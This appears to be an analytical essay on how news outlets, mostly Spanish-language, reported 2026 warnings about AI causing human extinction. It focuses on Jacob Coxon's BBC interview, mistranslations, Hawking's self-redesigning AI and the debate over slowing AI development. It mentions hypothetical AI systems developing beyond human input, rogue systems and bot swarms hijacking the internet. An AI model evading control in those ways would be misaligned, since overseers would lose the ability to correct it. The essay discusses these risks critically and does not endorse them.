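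EFE began by distinguishing agentic from generative AI, which BBC Mundo's three stages don't do. Alicia Ortiz de Zárate, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid, explained that the debate is about *agentic* AI, meaning systems that act with more autonomy and less human supervision. Mayo contrasted this with the generative AI people know from ChatGPT, which searches for, organises and creates content.

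This is an improvement, because a system's intelligence and its freedom to act are separate matters. People can check each answer from a very capable model that only answers questions before they use it, but they have no such chance with a less capable model that has access to a bank account and permission to act overnight. The DeepMind researchers made a similar point when they rated autonomy on a separate scale from ability.

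This contrast between agents and generative models is overstated, though, because most agents are generative models connected to tools and running in a loop. The model writes a command, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. The same model can answer a homework question in one window and operate a computer in another, so the alarm also involves the technology behind ChatGPT.

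Latin American newspapers republished EFE's article, much as they did BBC Mundo's, but framed it differently. Ecuador's La República kept EFE's headline and its question about extinction in the opening lines (Jijón, 2026, *La inteligencia artificial «se nos va de las manos»*). *La IA se nos va de las manos* (2026), in Mexico's El Universal, instead warns in its summary that the more autonomous AI becomes, the harder it will be to determine who is responsible for what it does. The summary adds that experts doubt whether slowing AI's development will be enough.

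## Interviews and the argument over slowing or regulating AI

### Stephen Hawking and the machine that redesigns itself

The BBC's best-known interview about AI and extinction was with the physicist Stephen Hawking in December 2014. Hawking had a degenerative disease and spoke through a synthesiser, and the interview was partly about Intel software he was trying out, which predicted words so that he could write faster. He told the BBC that primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, but that "the development of full artificial intelligence" could end the human race.

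Hawking expected an AI at that level to redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, an idea close to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. He thought people, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete and that the machines would supersede them. A software company can release dozens of versions in one human generation, which lasts about 25 years.

But people don't adapt only through biology. They went from riding horses to flying spacecraft with almost the same genes, by learning, building tools and changing their institutions. AI would have to outpace all of that, which is harder than outpacing evolution. People could also be superseded without dying out, as horses were by cars. Hawking's argument is incomplete without a reason why the machines would leave no room for people.

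Hawking's warning changed a little in Spanish. A news site in the Dominican Republic, ensegundos.do, quoted him on "el completo desarrollo de la inteligencia artificial" (the full development of AI), which moved "full" from "AI" to "development". Hawking meant a particular kind of AI, one that could match people, not the completion of a process already under way. The report's opening sentence dropped "full" altogether. The translation also softened his claim that the machine *would* take off on its own, using "podría" (could).

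The Dominican report mentioned *Terminator* and *Blade Runner* before quoting Hawking. It left out Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who told the BBC that people would stay in charge of the technology for a decently long time. When Hawking asked internet companies to do more about a threat, he meant the criminals and terrorists who used their services, not AI. He said the difficulty was doing this without giving up freedom and privacy.

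### Jacob Coxon's forecast

Nearly twelve years later, another BBC interviewee, Jacob Coxon, made the film comparison himself. He said the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow* (2026).

Coxon is British and was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from vast amounts of text. TechSpot reported that he was at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, from July 2023 until he moved to Anthropic in July 2026. The headlines call him a former Anthropic researcher, but he had worked there for only about two months. Egypt Independent described him as relatively junior.

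Coxon's resignation post on X had more than 165 million views by 12 September, according to González's article for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, *La semana en la que los investigadores de IA predijeron el fin* (2026). In the post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes in English, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". González's Spanish version mistakenly uses the plural verb "podrían", so the builders seem to believe that they themselves could kill everyone.

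The post was about what other people believe, but Coxon gave his own forecast on Laura Kuenssberg's Sunday programme on 13 September. In BBC Mundo's version, which MDZ Online republished in *Los empleados estamos aterrados*, he believes there is "una gran probabilidad" that we will all die "en un futuro inmediato" unless we slow the current pace of progress.

The condition is easy to overlook. Someone might put the chance of extinction at 30% without a slowdown and 5% with one, and the chance of a slowdown at 50%. Their overall estimate would be 17.5%, so they can agree with Coxon and still expect humanity to survive. González's headline, in which AI researchers "predicted the end of humanity", includes neither a condition nor a "could".

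The translation also seems to make the timing more urgent. *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), published in Pakistan by The News International, quotes the words "a strong chance" and paraphrases the timing as the near term. "Gran probabilidad" is a fair translation of "a strong chance", but "futuro inmediato" sounds more like months than years. "A corto plazo" would have been closer to "near term".

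### What Coxon offered as evidence

Much of Coxon's evidence was testimony about his colleagues. The fullest Spanish quotations are in *Jacob Coxon* (2026), by the Mexican outlet Aristegui Noticias. He describes people who worry about the fate of humanity over the next two years and may be thinking of buying land because they fear the instability that rapid AI progress will bring.

If they do buy land, spending the money is better evidence of their sincerity than anything they say. But a plot in the country might protect its owner from riots or food shortages and would be no use against human extinction, so the example supports a milder fear than the one in Coxon's forecast.

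Coxon also told Kuenssberg that many of the people doing the actual programming believe there is a probability of humanity disappearing. Aristegui Noticias put an ellipsis after the word "probabilidad", where a speaker would say how large it was, so the sentence as printed could mean a probability of 1% or 50%.

Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*, from India, reports that he also pointed to a recent incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Outsiders can investigate an incident, but they can't easily check the claim in his post that executives sound sensible in the press and admit their fear in private. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher with the estimate of more than 10%, did agree with him publicly within hours, however.

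### "Frightened" or "terrified"

BBC Mundo translated the interview's key phrase in three ways over two days. The original English is almost certainly "genuinely frightened", which The News International put in quotation marks. *Forlod sit job i protest* (Hougaard, 2026), a report for the Danish tabloid B.T., quotes a Danish phrase that translates back to the same two words.

| Where | Wording | Literal meaning |
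|---|---|---|
| The News International | genuinely frightened | |
| BBC Mundo, headline, 13 September | estamos aterrados | we are terrified |
| BBC Mundo, first sentence, 13 September | miedo genuino | genuine fear |
| BBC Mundo, explainer, 14 September | genuinamente asustados | genuinely frightened |
| Aristegui Noticias, quotation | realmente asustados | really frightened |
| Hougaard | oprigtigt bange | sincerely afraid |

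The explainer's version is the closest, nearly word for word. "Miedo genuino" turns the adjective into a noun but is about as strong. "Aterrados" is clearly stronger, and BBC Mundo used it where the most people would see it.

The headline also changes who is afraid. In the longer quotation, Coxon says that the people who work there "están" (are) frightened. The headline's "Los empleados estamos aterrados" ("We employees are terrified") counts him among the staff he had left five days earlier, so a description of other people's fear reads as an admission of his own. He may well share that fear, but the headline presents the words as a direct quotation, and the longer passage makes it doubtful that he said them.

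The accounts also differ on how many people are frightened. "Los empleados" suggests the whole workforce, and Hougaard's summary goes further, with "samtlige ansatte" (every single employee) at AI companies strongly worried. Coxon's remark about extinction refers only to "many", so some colleagues may disagree.

English-language outlets made mistakes too. Egypt Independent reported Hubinger's estimate as *under* 10%, but the post has a "more than" sign when Newport quotes it in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Someone apparently read the sign backwards.

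### What three outlets kept

Aristegui Noticias published its article on the day of the interview. Its opening sentence closely follows BBC Mundo's, including the speed of the advances and what it could mean for humanity, but replaces "miedo genuino" with "aterradas", the word from the headline. The article makes up for this with long quotations. These keep the hesitations of speech, including a "sí" in the middle of the forecast, so somebody probably worked from the recording. However, the summary under the headline uses the line from X about the end of the decade, and the condition appears only well into the text.

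Two days later, Perfil's *Ex investigador de Anthropic alertó sobre el avance de la IA* (2026) kept "Los empleados estamos aterrados" at the top of its page, but used the calmer title cited here for search results and social media. The Argentine outlet's two-sentence summary mentions "miedo genuino", a *possible* threat to humanity, the renewed calls for regulation and the criticism. BBC Mundo's headline refers to criticism of Coxon's warning, while Perfil's summary refers to criticism of Anthropic, which Coxon had just left, and its commercial interests.

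Pulzo's *Miedo genuino* (2026), from Colombia, uses the more accurate quotation in its headline and attributes the fear to "varios trabajadores" (several workers). It presents the story as a look at life inside AI companies. Neither the headline nor the summary mentions extinction, a slowdown, regulation or any critic, so a reader could take it for a story about stress at work.

### The criticism

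BBC Mundo's headline ends "y por qué genera críticas" (and why it is drawing criticism). The first doubts in the article come from people who questioned the motives of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had just called for slower development.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, questioned Coxon's expertise, comparing asking him about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The comparison is partly fair, because a researcher learns from pretraining how quickly models improve, but not much about how a pandemic spreads or whether governments could shut down a rogue system. But Delangue can't refer people to an equivalent of climatologists, because there is no settled science of AI extinction. The closest field is alignment research, and Hubinger, who leads such work at Anthropic, sided with Coxon. Delangue later offered to help with the solutions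 Amodei had proposed.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia reportedly dismissed the warnings outright at a Goldman Sachs conference and has called talk of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", without giving an argument.

Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune, more practically, that Coxon didn't tell people what to do. This was fair on 10 September. Three days later, Coxon partly answered the complaint on the BBC, where he supported the colleagues who want regulation and said that a slowdown would work only if it included China. But that is advice for governments and does little for frightened readers.

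Newport found the resignation less shocking than the replies from people who stayed. If Hubinger believes his own number, why does he keep working there? According to Open Magazine, Coxon's explanation is that Anthropic understands the danger but fears that a less responsible company would develop the technology first. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes.

### The call to slow down

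Amodei published his appeal on Saturday 12 September. He wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, that progress would still seem fast, and that people should use the extra time wisely. He didn't ask for a halt. He argued that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. His examples of the dangers included swarms of bots hijacking parts of the internet, which The News International put at six months to a year away. His competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him.

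How much a slowdown helps depends on how much time researchers need and how people use the extra time. If AI would otherwise reach a dangerous level in two years, halving the pace gives researchers four. That is enough if they need three years to learn how to control such a system, but not if they need ten or if the companies spend the time on other products.

Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, had made a similar case on the BBC's *Newsnight* in June. He said AI companies can accelerate but have no "brake pedal", MyJoyOnline reported. He wanted the option of slowing down, and eventually new regulations, because AI was approaching a point where it could develop without human input. Clark's position is easier to accept than Coxon's, since someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still want the option of slowing down.

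An AI company that considers itself more careful than its rivals has a reason not to slow down alone. Suppose Anthropic's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if they lead the race, 15% if a less careful rival does and 4% if everybody slows down. By their own figures, dropping out alone would raise the risk, while a joint slowdown would greatly reduce it. Other companies can reason the same way, but they can't all be right about being the careful one. A binding rule would let each of them slow down without having to trust the others.

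The companies' own promises are a weak substitute for regulation. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to regulate the technology and slow it down. Egypt Independent, which reported on the letter, also cites a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that capabilities are advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them.

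China is the hardest part of slowing AI, because a US law would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not their Chinese competitors. Coxon thinks a slowdown without those competitors would give the lead to whoever kept going. This is better treated as a reason to negotiate, with some way for each side to check that the other is complying, though it can also be used as an excuse for never slowing down.

### Do the companies' motives matter?

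Critics in BBC Mundo's September explainer suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation to entrench their lead. Regulation could have that effect, because a $20 million safety test would be a small expense for OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business. A slowdown could also help whichever company is ahead when it begins.

A speaker's motive affects how much a warning should persuade anyone, though it doesn't settle whether the warning is true. A reader might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that AI poses a grave danger. If a company would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it isn't, its warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 11%. If someone with nothing to gain would warn 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, the same warning should raise the estimate to 25%.

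Coxon is closer to the second case. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested and had nothing to gain from pushing up the company's valuation. The charge of self-interest therefore fits him much less well than it fits Amodei. He could still be wrong. People who share an office and read the same arguments tend to share mistakes, so agreement among many frightened colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view independently.

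The suspicion about entrenchment is more useful for judging a particular law than for judging how dangerous AI is. Legislators can exempt small developers or have the government pay for the tests. If OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied against provisions like these, that would be much stronger evidence for the critics' view than the fact that both companies want rules.
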